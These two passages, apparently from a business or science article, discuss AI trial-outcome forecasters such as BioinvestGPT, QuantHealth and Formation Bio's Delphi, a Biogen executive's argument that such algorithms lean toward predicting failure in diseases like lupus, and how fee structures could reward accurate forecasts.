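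All the companies that predict success or failure face doubts from the people whose drugs they assess. BioinvestGPT expects Biogen's litifilimab to fail in two phase 3 lupus trials, with results due before the end of 2026. Diana Gallagher, who heads clinical development in immunology at Biogen, told Beasley that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm trained on past trials may tend to predict failure. Gallagher has an obvious interest in the drug, but the argument is sound, because a sponsor that always followed such an algorithm would never develop the first drug that works in a disease where others have failed.

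Formation Bio is QuantHealth's closest rival in what it predicts. Sanofi has invested in both companies, so it hasn't committed to QuantHealth's approach. Formation Bio also has a stronger incentive to be accurate. If its Delphi system wrongly predicts success, the company can lose money on a drug it has bought, whereas QuantHealth can collect its fee years before anyone knows the result. A sponsor could reduce that difference by holding back part of the fee until the trial results are known and paying it only if QuantHealth's recorded forecast was more accurate than the base rate.
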